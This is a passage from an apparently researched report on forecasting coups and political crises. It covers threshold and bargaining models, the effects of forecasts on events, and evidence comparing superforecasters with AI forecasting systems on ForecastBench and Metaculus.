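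Suppose F(n) is the number of officers whose threshold is n or less. If n officers have joined so far, F(n) will have joined after the next step, and the revolt stops growing when F(n) = n. In the first group F(1) is 2, so a second officer joins the first. In the second group F(1) is 1, so the revolt stops there. The average threshold is 49.50 in the first group and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for any survey of morale to detect. Granovetter points out that newspapers would nevertheless report a crowd of radicals in the first group and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

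The example applies more directly to whether a coup succeeds than to whether anyone attempts one. If the lone officer openly tried to seize power, coders might still record a failed attempt. But an officer who expects to be alone has a good reason not to try.

Granovetter's model also assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes act too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3%. They gave groups of 100 people thresholds drawn from a bell curve that Granovetter had found to be especially unstable. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the revolts reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. Small errors made the outcome more predictable. Virtually all the revolts then reached everyone within 25 rounds, because eventually somebody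 joined before their threshold was met, which gave others enough company to join too.

This helped much less in groups of ten, where outcomes varied almost as widely as with exact thresholds. In some groups that were less willing to revolt, the errors made forecasting harder. Normally no one in these groups would have started a revolt, but with the errors a few revolts began by accident and spread.

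A coup plot is probably more like the groups of ten. It starts with few people and may be over within hours, so chance errors have little time to fill a gap. The simulated rebels could also change their minds without penalty, which an officer who has fired on the presidential palace cannot do. Macy and Evtushenko's result therefore offers more hope for forecasting mass uprisings than for forecasting coups.

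### Hidden opposition

Kuran's theory explains why people often aren't honest about their thresholds, which makes it harder to forecast from them. In his model, each person chooses a public position by weighing its rewards and punishments against the discomfort of hiding a private view. He calls this hiding "preference falsification". Opposition becomes safer as it grows, so each person's choice depends on how many others they expect to oppose the government.

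In one of his examples, nobody openly opposes the government at first. If people come to expect that more than 20% will oppose it openly, enough of them join to raise that expectation further, and the movement grows until it includes everyone. If they expect only 10%, too few join, and the opposition shrinks back to nothing. In another example, private discontent has risen, which lowers that threshold to 15%, but open opposition is still zero, so an observer would see no change.

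A small event can then have a very large effect. Kuran describes how several crowds happened to meet in Petrograd on 23 February 1917. People were queuing because of rumours about food shortages, 20,000 locked-out workers were in the streets, off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women were leaving their factories to march for Women's Day. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front. The recruits who had replaced them stopped functioning as a force when they met the crowds, and the dynasty fell within four days.

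Kuran's definition of revolution excludes coups that merely replace one set of leaders with another. His reasoning should apply at least as strongly to officers, since they risk harsher punishment for disloyal talk, but he did not test it on them.

This explanation is hard to test. After a revolution, people have good reasons to claim that they always opposed the old government, as Kuran acknowledges, so their testimony can't establish what they thought beforehand. Hindsight also distorts historians' judgement. In experiments that Kuran cites, even people trained to resist hindsight overestimated what they and others could have known in advance. Kuran's *Now out of Never* gives a similar explanation for the revolutions of 1989, and the evidence there is also disputed. Three German social scientists used surveys to argue that East Germans protested because they overestimated their chances,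 but the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who reviewed their book, considered the survey data inadequate.

*Can Understanding Undermine Explanation* (Kurzman, 2011) gives a more pessimistic account of Iran. Kurzman argues that confusion dominated the experience of revolution, and that people acted largely on their best guesses about what others would do. Those guesses could change quickly, in ways neither participants nor observers could predict.

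The two accounts have different implications for forecasting. If people in Iran had settled views and hid them, a secret ballot would have exposed the danger. Kuran hoped that researchers might soon track hidden discontent, and mentioned promising work at the Allensbach Institute in Germany. If Kurzman is right, a secret ballot might have recorded what people wanted, but not what they would do a week later, because they did not yet know.

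### Bluffing and the chance of war

Soldiers and governments also hide information from each other when they bargain. The standard theory comes from research on war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fight when war harms both sides and they could avoid that harm by agreeing on its likely result in advance.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and war would cost each side $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the prize is worth 1, state A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides a and b, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − a and p + b. Fearon shows that such a range always exists if the prize is divisible and neither leader likes gambling for its own sake.

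Leaders can still miss this range, because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to lie about them. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A bluffing state would have said the same thing, and the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

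An attacker often has an even stronger reason to keep quiet. In February 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If Japan had explained its plans to correct the Russians' mistake, a first strike would have been less likely to succeed.

The model also shows how much an outsider can know. Suppose again that the prize is worth 1 and each side has an even chance of winning a war. A makes a final offer, and B must accept it or fight. War would reduce A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by an amount between 0 and 0.4. Every value in that range is equally likely, and only B knows the true one.

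If A demands 0.5 + d, B is left with 0.5 − d. Fighting is worth 0.5 minus the cost of war to B, so B fights if that cost is below d. The chance of this is d/0.4, which makes A's expected payoff

(d/0.4)(0.5 − 0.1) + (1 − d/0.4)(0.5 + d)

A's expected payoff is highest, at about 0.56, when d is 0.15. A therefore demands 0.65, and the chance of war is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%. A could have guaranteed peace by asking for half, but its expected payoff would then be only 0.50.

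The best forecast available to an outsider who knows every public fact, including A's demand, is a 37.5% chance of war. Its expected Brier score is 0.234, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But B knows its own cost, so once it has heard A's demand it knows whether it will fight. Even a spy who learned only whether B's cost was below or above 0.2 could put the chance of war at 75% if it was below and zero if it was above, which would lower the expected Brier score to 0.094.

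*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) concludes from Fearon's theory that researchers can't predict which crises will become wars. The error term is the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained. Gartzke argues that the two sides take everything they know about power and resolve into account in their offers, so only what they don't know can cause a war, and researchers rarely know more than the governments do. He compares this to financial markets, where prices already reflect public information, so only surprises move them. Researchers can identify the many pairs of states that won't fight, but he expects their forecasts to do little better than chance among the pairs that might.

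Gartzke supported this with a proof, based on the $100 example, in which the chance of war came out at exactly 50%. Four years later, he and Damon Coletta corrected a mistake in the proof in *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003). In the original proof, A aimed its demand at the average opponent, so half of all possible opponents would fight. A rational A would demand less, because war costs it money too. If war costs A $20 and costs B anything from zero to C dollars, the correct chance of war is 1/2 − 10/C. Gartzke had assumed that C was at most $50, so the chance is at most 30%, and it is zero if C is $20 or less.

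The central idea still holds after the correction. Leaders can stumble into a war that neither they nor anyone else could have predicted with confidence. But war is no longer a coin toss, which matters for forecasting because a public fact can now change the odds. In the example with the final offer, raising A's known cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the chance of war from 37.5% to 12.5%. Bargaining therefore does not absorb all public information, contrary to what Gartzke had suggested.

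Coletta and Gartzke are less hopeful, because researchers can seldom measure well what either side would lose by fighting. Researchers therefore don't know what share of crises should end in war if the theory is correct, which makes the theory very difficult to refute.

Fearon and Gartzke wrote about bargaining between states, but rulers and soldiers bargain too. A government that doesn't know how angry its troops are may offer too little back pay, and soldiers have good reason to exaggerate their anger. Mutinies over pay, such as the one in Abidjan in 1999, seem to fit the model fairly well.

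Gartzke's argument may fit some coups badly, because the problem is distrust rather than ignorance. A president can promise not to dismiss a suspected commander, but the commander may doubt that the promise will hold once the danger has passed. This is a commitment problem, and it can lead to violence even when both sides know each other's strength. Gartzke thinks commitment problems cause few wars between states, but he notes that they appear to be more prominent in civil wars. If they are also common in coups, forecasters have more to work with than his argument implies, because outsiders can sometimes find out about a planned dismissal.

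### When a forecast changes the event

In the bargaining example, the spy who learned that B's cost was below 0.2 put the chance of war at 75%. If A hears this and believes it, A's best demand falls from 0.65 to 0.55, and the chance of war falls to 25%. If peace follows, the spy's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56, which looks like a bad mistake, although the forecast was accurate when the spy made it and may have prevented a war.

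Coups are hard to forecast partly because plotters hide their plans from anyone who might warn the ruler. In Sierra Leone in 1992, the officers hid their plan even from many of their own troops. Rulers who suspect a plot can also arrest people, move units or raise pay to prevent it. Kuran ends his paper by warning that announcing a high risk of revolution "may precipitate a revolution", or may prevent one by prompting the government to act.

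A public warning of a coup could also help a ruler stop the plot, or it could make a coup more likely. Discontented officers might learn from it that others share their discontent, which is what they need to know in Singh's coordination game, and a commander who now expects to be purged might strike first.

There is little direct evidence on how often any of this happens. Kuran gives no estimate. Gassebner and colleagues found that purges go with a higher risk of coups, but this could be because purges provoke officers or because rulers carry out purges after discovering a real plot. Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, so a coup that a warning prevented usually doesn't appear in their data.

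When governments act on a model's warnings, its accuracy scores could fall sharply. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 country-years a 20% risk of a coup attempt and another 900 a 2% risk. About 38 attempts should follow, 20 of them in the high-risk group. Now suppose the governments in that group act on the warning and prevent half of the 20. If each 20% forecast counts as an alarm, precision falls from 20% to 10%, recall from 53% to 36%, and the AUC-ROC from 0.72 to 0.63. The model looks much worse because its warnings prevented ten coup attempts. Warnings that provoked coups would inflate its scores.

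Rulers' reactions to forecasts probably haven't distorted the scores of the published coup models much. Most of those scores come from tests on past years, before the forecasts existed. Even a forecast published in advance would tell most rulers little they didn't already know. The president of Burundi, for example, would have known that coups were possible there without seeing an American ranking. The historical data also include the effects of rulers' ordinary precautions, so the models already estimate the risk of coup attempts that happen despite those precautions.

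A ruler could act immediately on a forecast that named a regiment and a weekend, and if no coup followed, it would be hard to tell whether the ruler had prevented one or the forecast had been wrong. The forecasts that would be most valuable to a government are therefore also the hardest to score. If governments came to rely on them, flagged countries would look fairly safe in the record, and models trained on that record would underestimate the danger wherever the warnings stopped or rulers ignored them.

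### Probabilities without certainty

Some people read these theories as proof that forecasting political crises is hopeless. The usual reply is that people can still say what is likely, although nobody can predict exactly what will happen, or where and when. A commenter on Kurzman and Hasnain's article *When Forecasts Fail* makes this argument about Israelis and Palestinians.

The theories themselves support this reply. In the bargaining example, a 37.5% chance of war would frustrate a diplomat who wants to know whether one will start next week. But it would be very useful to someone deciding whether to stock a field hospital, especially if the chance in most other disputes was below 1%.

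The threshold model also produces probabilities. Suppose a forecaster knows only that each of the 100 officers has a threshold equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. The chance that all of them join is 101⁹⁹/100¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7%. The forecaster can't say which army will revolt, but across thousands of such armies about 2.7% would, so the forecast is calibrated.

These theories could be used to excuse bad forecasts. A missed coup may have been unpredictable, or the forecaster may have ignored reports that a better one would have used, and a single case rarely shows which. A fairer test would include only countries where a coup is a serious possibility. If Gartzke's original argument carries over to coups, a model's AUC-ROC among the 25 riskiest countries should be close to 0.5, even if it is above 0.8 for the whole world. A worldwide score can't test this argument, because it depends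 mostly on comparisons between risky countries and safe ones.

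## How good are the best human and AI forecasters on political questions?

A forecaster who follows the news can use facts that coup models leave out, such as the dismissal of a general or a mutiny at one garrison. On political questions in general, the best human forecasters are clearly better than ordinary ones, and in 2026 the best AI forecasters have scored about as well as the best humans. But none of the projects described below reports separate scores for coups.

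### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find the best way to collect and combine forecasts of world events. Each research team recruited forecasters, asked them IARPA's questions and submitted combined probabilities. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

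The project had over 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026). Each question had a deadline and an answer that IARPA could check. One was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Some questions had more than two possible answers, and some applied only if another event happened first. The 303 unconditional yes-or-no questions received 694,442 forecasts, with horizons of one to 549 days.

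The project also experimented on its volunteers by training some of them in probabilistic reasoning and having some work in teams and others alone. At the end of each season it called roughly the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next. If luck alone had put them there, only about 2% would have stayed.

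Martin writes that the project was also more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information. One of the two sources cited for this is Good Judgment, a company that Mellers co-founded and that sells forecasts, so it has an interest in the claim. If the claim is right, classified information didn't help much on the tournament's questions. It would probably help more in forecasting a coup, since plotters hide the facts a forecaster needs.

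Accuracy falls as forecasters look further ahead, partly because they know less and partly because more can happen. Suppose an event has a steady daily risk that adds up to 20% over 100 days. With 100 days left, a forecaster who knows only this risk should say 20% and can expect a Brier score of 0.16. With ten days left and no event so far, the same forecaster should say 2.2% and can expect a score of 0.022, about seven times better, despite having learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. A tournament's average scores therefore depend heavily on how many of the forecasts are made close to the deadline.

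This effect can't explain the superforecasters' advantage. According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead.

The project gained further accuracy from the way it combined forecasts. Martin reconstructs one such method, which uses the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and gives more weight to people who have good records and update often. It then moves the weighted average p away from 50%, to

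pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

with a = 1.5, so 70% becomes 78%. The usual reason for this step is that each forecaster knows only some of the relevant facts and is rightly cautious, while the group as a whole knows more and can be bolder.

Martin's combined forecast had an AUC-ROC of 0.985, against about 0.81 for the yearly coup models. The two figures aren't comparable, because the tournament's questions covered many subjects and many of the forecasts were made shortly before the answer was known. The bolder combination could make forecasts worse on coup questions, because it turns 5% into 1.2%. If everyone in the group says 5% for the same reason, such as the country's structural risk, combining their forecasts adds no information, and 5% is the better forecast.

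### Bias, information and noise

Superforecasters could be more accurate because they make fewer systematic mistakes, know more or are more consistent. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the Good Judgment data to separate these explanations. Bias is systematic error, such as always putting the risk of war too high. Information is how much a forecaster's knowledge reveals about the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

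Their example is a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone who knows neither result should say 25%, and can expect a Brier score of 0.188. Someone who learns the first result should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head, which improves the expected score to 0.125. If that person wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, they will say 60% after a head, and this bias worsens the expected score slightly, to 0.130.

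Noise can do much more damage. Suppose a forecaster hears the results of two tosses but doesn't realise that one comes from an unrelated game. They say 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. They are wrong a quarter of the time, for a Brier score of 0.25. They know as much about the real game as the person who scored 0.125, but do worse than the person who knew nothing.

In the full model, an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals, Z\*, is above zero. A forecaster forms an impression Z of that sum. On a scale where Z\* has a variance of 1,

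- bias = the average of Z minus the average of Z\*
- information = Cov(Z, Z\*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two move together. Someone with information of 1 and no bias or noise would predict every outcome. The components can't be estimated from a single forecast, but they can be from many forecasts by two groups, such as people with and without training.

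Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction accounted for the largest share of the gains from the project's three methods, which were training, teamwork and picking out talented forecasters. This was true even of training, which was meant to reduce bias. According to 2023 slides from INSEAD, the business school where Satopää works, training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while teamwork and selection also reduced bias and improved information. Reducing noise helped at every time horizon, while bias mattered more early on and information mattered more later. Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?* also names lower noise as the superforecasters' greatest advantage over regular forecasters.

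These results help explain why averaging forecasts works. If ten forecasters make independent random errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts cuts the variance of the error to a tenth. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing random error, whereas prediction markets and some more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

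Averaging forecasts helps only partly with coups. Analysts who read the same reports on Niger may well give probabilities from 2% to 20%, and averaging them would remove much of that scatter with almost no effort. But averaging the forecasts of a hundred analysts in Freetown in 1992 would not have revealed the plan that the officers were keeping from their own troops.

### How an AI forecaster works

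An AI forecaster usually searches for information, estimates a probability, repeats the estimate and adjusts the result. The system built by the company Cassi AI first breaks the question into smaller ones and turns them into search queries. It then filters the results for relevance and date, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026.

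The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes the prompt that its own simple bots use for the second step. The language model receives the question, the rules for deciding the answer, the date and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It must also give extra weight to the status quo because, according to the prompt, "the world changes slowly most of the time". On a question about a coup next month, this advice should produce a low probability, which will nearly always look right afterwards.

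Most systems then run the estimate several times, often with different models, and take the average or median. Finally, they may correct the result for past errors. For example, if a bot's 80% forecasts have come true only 70% of the time, the developer can fit a curve that moves future 80% forecasts closer to 70%.

Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews the evidence for using search, correcting forecasts and making more model calls. In a live test of one system, the Brier score was 3.6 times worse without search. Fitting a correction curve improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In the autumn 2025 tournament, prizewinning bot makers averaged about 28 model calls per question, while the others averaged seven. The difference doesn't prove that more calls help, since skilled developers may simply spend more.

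Combining more bots' forecasts helps only up to a point. In spring 2026 the median forecast of the ten best bots did better than the single best bot, but a team of all 173 did clearly worse than the top ten. Some errors are basic. Some bots have mistaken an open question for a settled one and given a near-certain answer, and one developer lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error.

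Some successful bots keep their forecasts between a minimum and a maximum probability, which protects them from a disastrous score when they misread something. This could work poorly for coups. A bot with a minimum of 1% that forecast every country every month would predict at least 19 coup attempts a year among 161 countries. The example in the first section had five attempts a year, which is an average monthly risk of 0.26% per country.

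The main advantage of AI forecasters is how much work they can do. De Neufville (2026), a human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that such systems could compete with the best humans, partly because they lack the judgement people acquire from experience. He now thinks that judgement matters less than he believed, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long. The systems still have trouble reading some web pages, and they are sometimes overconfident or miss connections that another forecaster would make.

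### When the answer leaks into the test

Developers can test a system quickly by asking it about events that have already happened. But the test is worthless if the system has access to the answer, a problem called leakage. Suppose someone asks a model today to forecast, as of 27 August 2026, whether soldiers in Niger will revolt that week. The model's training data may include reports of the fighting in Niamey. Even if it doesn't, the model's search engine may find an article dated 20 August that an editor updated in September to mention the revolt.

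Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study cited in Metaculus's review, found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore the outcome and models whose training data didn't include it. Developers can use a model whose training data ends before the question date and block later search results, but search engines often get page dates wrong.

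Leakage has affected several early claims that AI had caught up with expert forecasters. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system was ahead only after a statistical correction that they didn't apply to the crowd, and another researcher could not reproduce the result on different questions. In its review, Metaculus also considered it plausible that the system's search results contained information from after the forecast date.

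Even a small amount of leakage can matter when scores are close. Another system, AIA Forecaster, had a reported Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread randomly and the system read 30 results per question, about 39% of questions would have at least one. Many of the leaks may have been trivial, and Metaculus considers this the most careful of the claims it reviewed, but the two scores differed by only 0.003.

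Tests on future questions avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers yet. But they are slow, and a system that can see human forecasts may copy them.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench is a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions, called dataset questions, come automatically from databases of share prices, economic statistics, political violence and similar series. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that the answers can't be in a model's training data because the events haven't happened yet.

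In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems, the best of which was Cassi's, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

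Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the institute says only that parity is likely. A larger problem is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those AI systems answered in 2026. The institute has to adjust for how hard the questions were, and it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

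Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The objection is serious because the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute could test the point directly by letting the next group work in teams.

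The company's other main objection is that AI systems can copy the current market price, which they are shown on market questions. The institute had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably did better. A system could therefore do very well on these questions by repeating the price, which would be sensible but wouldn't help with a coup question that nobody is trading on.

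By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list for dataset questions. These questions have no market price, so copying can't explain the results. The institute notes that dataset questions suit language models because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. Estimating a country's structural risk is the same kind of task, so AI forecasters may be especially good at that part of coup forecasting.

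### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus's FutureEval tests avoid most of these problems. People and bots answer the same new questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 season. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They were compared with a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on those 99. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

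Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the humans' probability. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better. If something happens that the bots put at 10% and the humans at 20%, the score is −69. Roughly speaking, an average of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcomes 18% less probability than the humans did, and an average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

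| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figure. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be chance, but the change from spring to summer 2026 could easily be chance. Neither season's results show whether human or AI forecasters are better.

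The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one from a year earlier, though the number of questions was about the same, so the two teams' forecasts must have differed much less from one question to the next. The obvious explanation is that the bots improved, but de Neufville points out that top human forecasters now use AI to find information and check their analysis, so the contest is partly between AI alone and people with AI.

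In the spring, the bots scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on 21 questions with numerical answers. If this pattern is real, it is a bad sign for coup forecasting, where most questions are yes or no. But Metaculus warns against putting much weight on these figures because the samples are so small.

Individual people still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot on the shared questions, but in summer only four did. The bots' team result was closer because combining forecasts removes some individual errors, as it does with people. The professionals won 64% of the questions in spring, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

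The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest, open to people and bots. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, during the summer cup, de Neufville found a bot called laertes in first place and AI systems in five of the top ten places. In September an AI won the cup for the first time and another came second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

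The cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval because luck plays a large part. Each season has only about fifty questions, and each additional bot gives AI another chance of a lucky winner. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. But the cup results agree in direction with the team comparison, and together they make it hard to argue that people still have a clear advantage on this kind of question. Good Judgment supported its doubts about parity by citing Metaculus's earlier results, in which the professionals led "by a large margin", but results published since then have largely removed that support.

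### How many of the questions are about coups?

The questions in these tournaments cover far more than politics. Metaculus lists 17 categories for spring 2026, from elections and geopolitics to sport, space and cryptocurrencies. Its two examples of typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver and whether OpenAI will file to go public. It doesn't report how many questions were in each category, or how many concerned coups or one leader's decision. There seems to be no such count for the Good Judgment Project, ForecastBench or the Metaculus Cup either.

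There would probably be few such questions, and fewer still in which a coup took place. Suppose all 99 shared questions in the spring season had asked whether a given country would have a coup attempt in the next month, and every country was as risky as Burundi was in 2017, at 12% a year. The monthly risk would be about 1.1%, so the organisers could expect about one attempt among the 99 questions. With countries of average risk, they would need about 385 questions for each attempt.

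A team's overall score therefore contains almost no information about how well it forecasts coups. If one of the 99 questions had been about a coup that took place, and the humans had put it at 30% and the bots at 10%, the bots would have scored −110 on it. That would have lowered their average by about 1.1 points, nearly as much as the gap in spring. If no question was about a coup that took place, a bot that always gave coups a probability close to zero would have lost nothing.

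Superforecasters have an excellent record on a broad mix of questions, but nobody has published enough of their coup forecasts to show whether they can identify the months when a coup is more likely. Even if AI has matched their overall record, that doesn't show how well it forecasts coups.

Questions about leaders' decisions are more common. For example, the spring Metaculus Cup included a question on whether the United States would attack Iran, a decision that depended heavily on one president. But these questions usually appear alongside others about elections and economic data, and the results are all combined into a single average.

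Interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are one of the few kinds of official decision on which forecasters have been compared separately. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on past decisions since November 2024, with controls to prevent information about the outcomes from leaking into its forecasts. The AI did about as well as the market but no better, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%.

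The Fed test is modest evidence about forecasting leaders' decisions in a crisis. The Fed meets eight times a year, so the test can cover only about a dozen decisions, and Good Judgment picked the example. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score for the September decision was 0.006, which left very little room to do better. Rate decisions are also unusually easy to forecast because a committee makes them on a fixed date and its members explain their thinking in public, whereas President Yoon gave no such signals before he declared martial law.

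### Forecasts about American democracy

*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts from political scientists, the forecasting crowd on Metaculus and AI systems on questions much closer to leaders' choices. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, surveyed 568 political scientists in July for the paper. The questions come from a list of 37 events that could erode American democracy in 2025 and 2026, 11 of which had already happened. They include mass pardons of people connected to the president and presidential orders aimed at critics, both of which a president can decide almost alone.

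The people and the AI systems gave similar forecasts for many of the events, including that more such pardons and orders were likely in 2027 and 2028. Experts and AI systems also rated it somewhat likely that the Justice Department would investigate or prosecute a prominent opposition figure in those years, but rated a conviction unlikely. This agreement is not surprising, because the administration had already done several of these things, and it is easier to forecast that a leader will repeat a decision than to forecast the first one.

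The AI systems gave a higher probability than the Metaculus crowd did that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator in the November 2026 midterms would refuse to concede. The experts' forecasts agreed with the crowd's, but only after Bright Line Watch had lowered them to correct for the experts' record of excessive pessimism. Specialists may know a great deal about a danger and still overestimate it, but these experts' bias can be corrected because it has gone in the same direction before.

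The forecasters also disagreed about how experts would rate American democracy at the end of the year. In July the experts rated it 60 out of 100. The Metaculus crowd expected the rating to fall to 51, lower than in any earlier survey, while the AI systems Mantic and FutureSearch each expected 56. The year-end survey should show which forecast was closer, but one result isn't enough to establish who forecasts better.

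The comparison shows where people and machines disagree, but it doesn't yet show who was right. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus figures to 11 August, so the Metaculus crowd had eight more weeks of news. The experts answered only six of the questions. A fair scoring would have to use forecasts made on the same day about the same events.

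### What a language model adds to a human forecast

An AI forecaster can help a government that already has a crowd forecast or a market price if it makes different mistakes from that source, even if it is no more accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows how a worse forecaster can improve a better one.

Suppose a crowd gives a 10% chance to each of 100 questions about coups in the coming year, when half of the countries actually have a 20% risk and the other half have almost none. A language model identifies the riskier half but overestimates the danger, giving those countries 50% and the rest 10%. On its own, the model is much worse than the crowd, with an expected Brier score of 0.13 against 0.09. But if an analyst moves the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way towards the model's, the riskier countries get 20%, their true risk, and the expected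 score improves to 0.085.

The best distance to move depends on whether the model tends to disagree in the right direction. If d is the model's forecast minus the crowd's, and e is the crowd's forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), the best fraction to move is

−E[de] / E[d²]

where E means the average over many questions. In the example, E[de] is −0.02 and E[d²] is 0.08, which gives a quarter. If the model's disagreements have nothing to do with the crowd's errors, E[de] is zero and the analyst should ignore the model, however confident it sounds.

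Tiwari and colleagues compared language models with existing forecasts on 4,974 questions from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and databases. To make the comparison fair, they first recalibrated the existing forecasts using the outcomes of earlier questions. The best language model on its own had a Brier score 24.94% worse than the recalibrated forecasts, but a weighted combination of the existing forecasts and the language models scored 3.35% better than the recalibrated forecasts alone.

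The models were open-weight systems from the gpt-oss and Llama families, well behind the best of 2026, and they answered without search. A current AI forecaster would probably do much better alone, but it might also use the same news as the crowd and so share more of the crowd's mistakes. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was about the same size, but the confidence interval included zero.

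The models helped most where few people were forecasting. The best combination gave the models a net weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the improvement was close to zero. A question about a mutiny in a small country is likely to attract few forecasters, so a model may improve the forecast, though Tiwari and colleagues didn't test mutinies or coups separately.

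They also found that a model's contribution roughly halved when it saw the existing forecast before giving its own. An analyst who wants a second opinion on the risk of a coup should therefore ask the model first and show it the crowd's forecast afterwards, if at all.

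## What did forecasters expect before four recent crises?

Tournament averages contain almost no information about coups, so this section looks at what forecasters expected before four particular crises. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, mutinied and drove towards Moscow. In December 2024 President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea. In October 2025 an army mutiny in Madagascar turned into a coup, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

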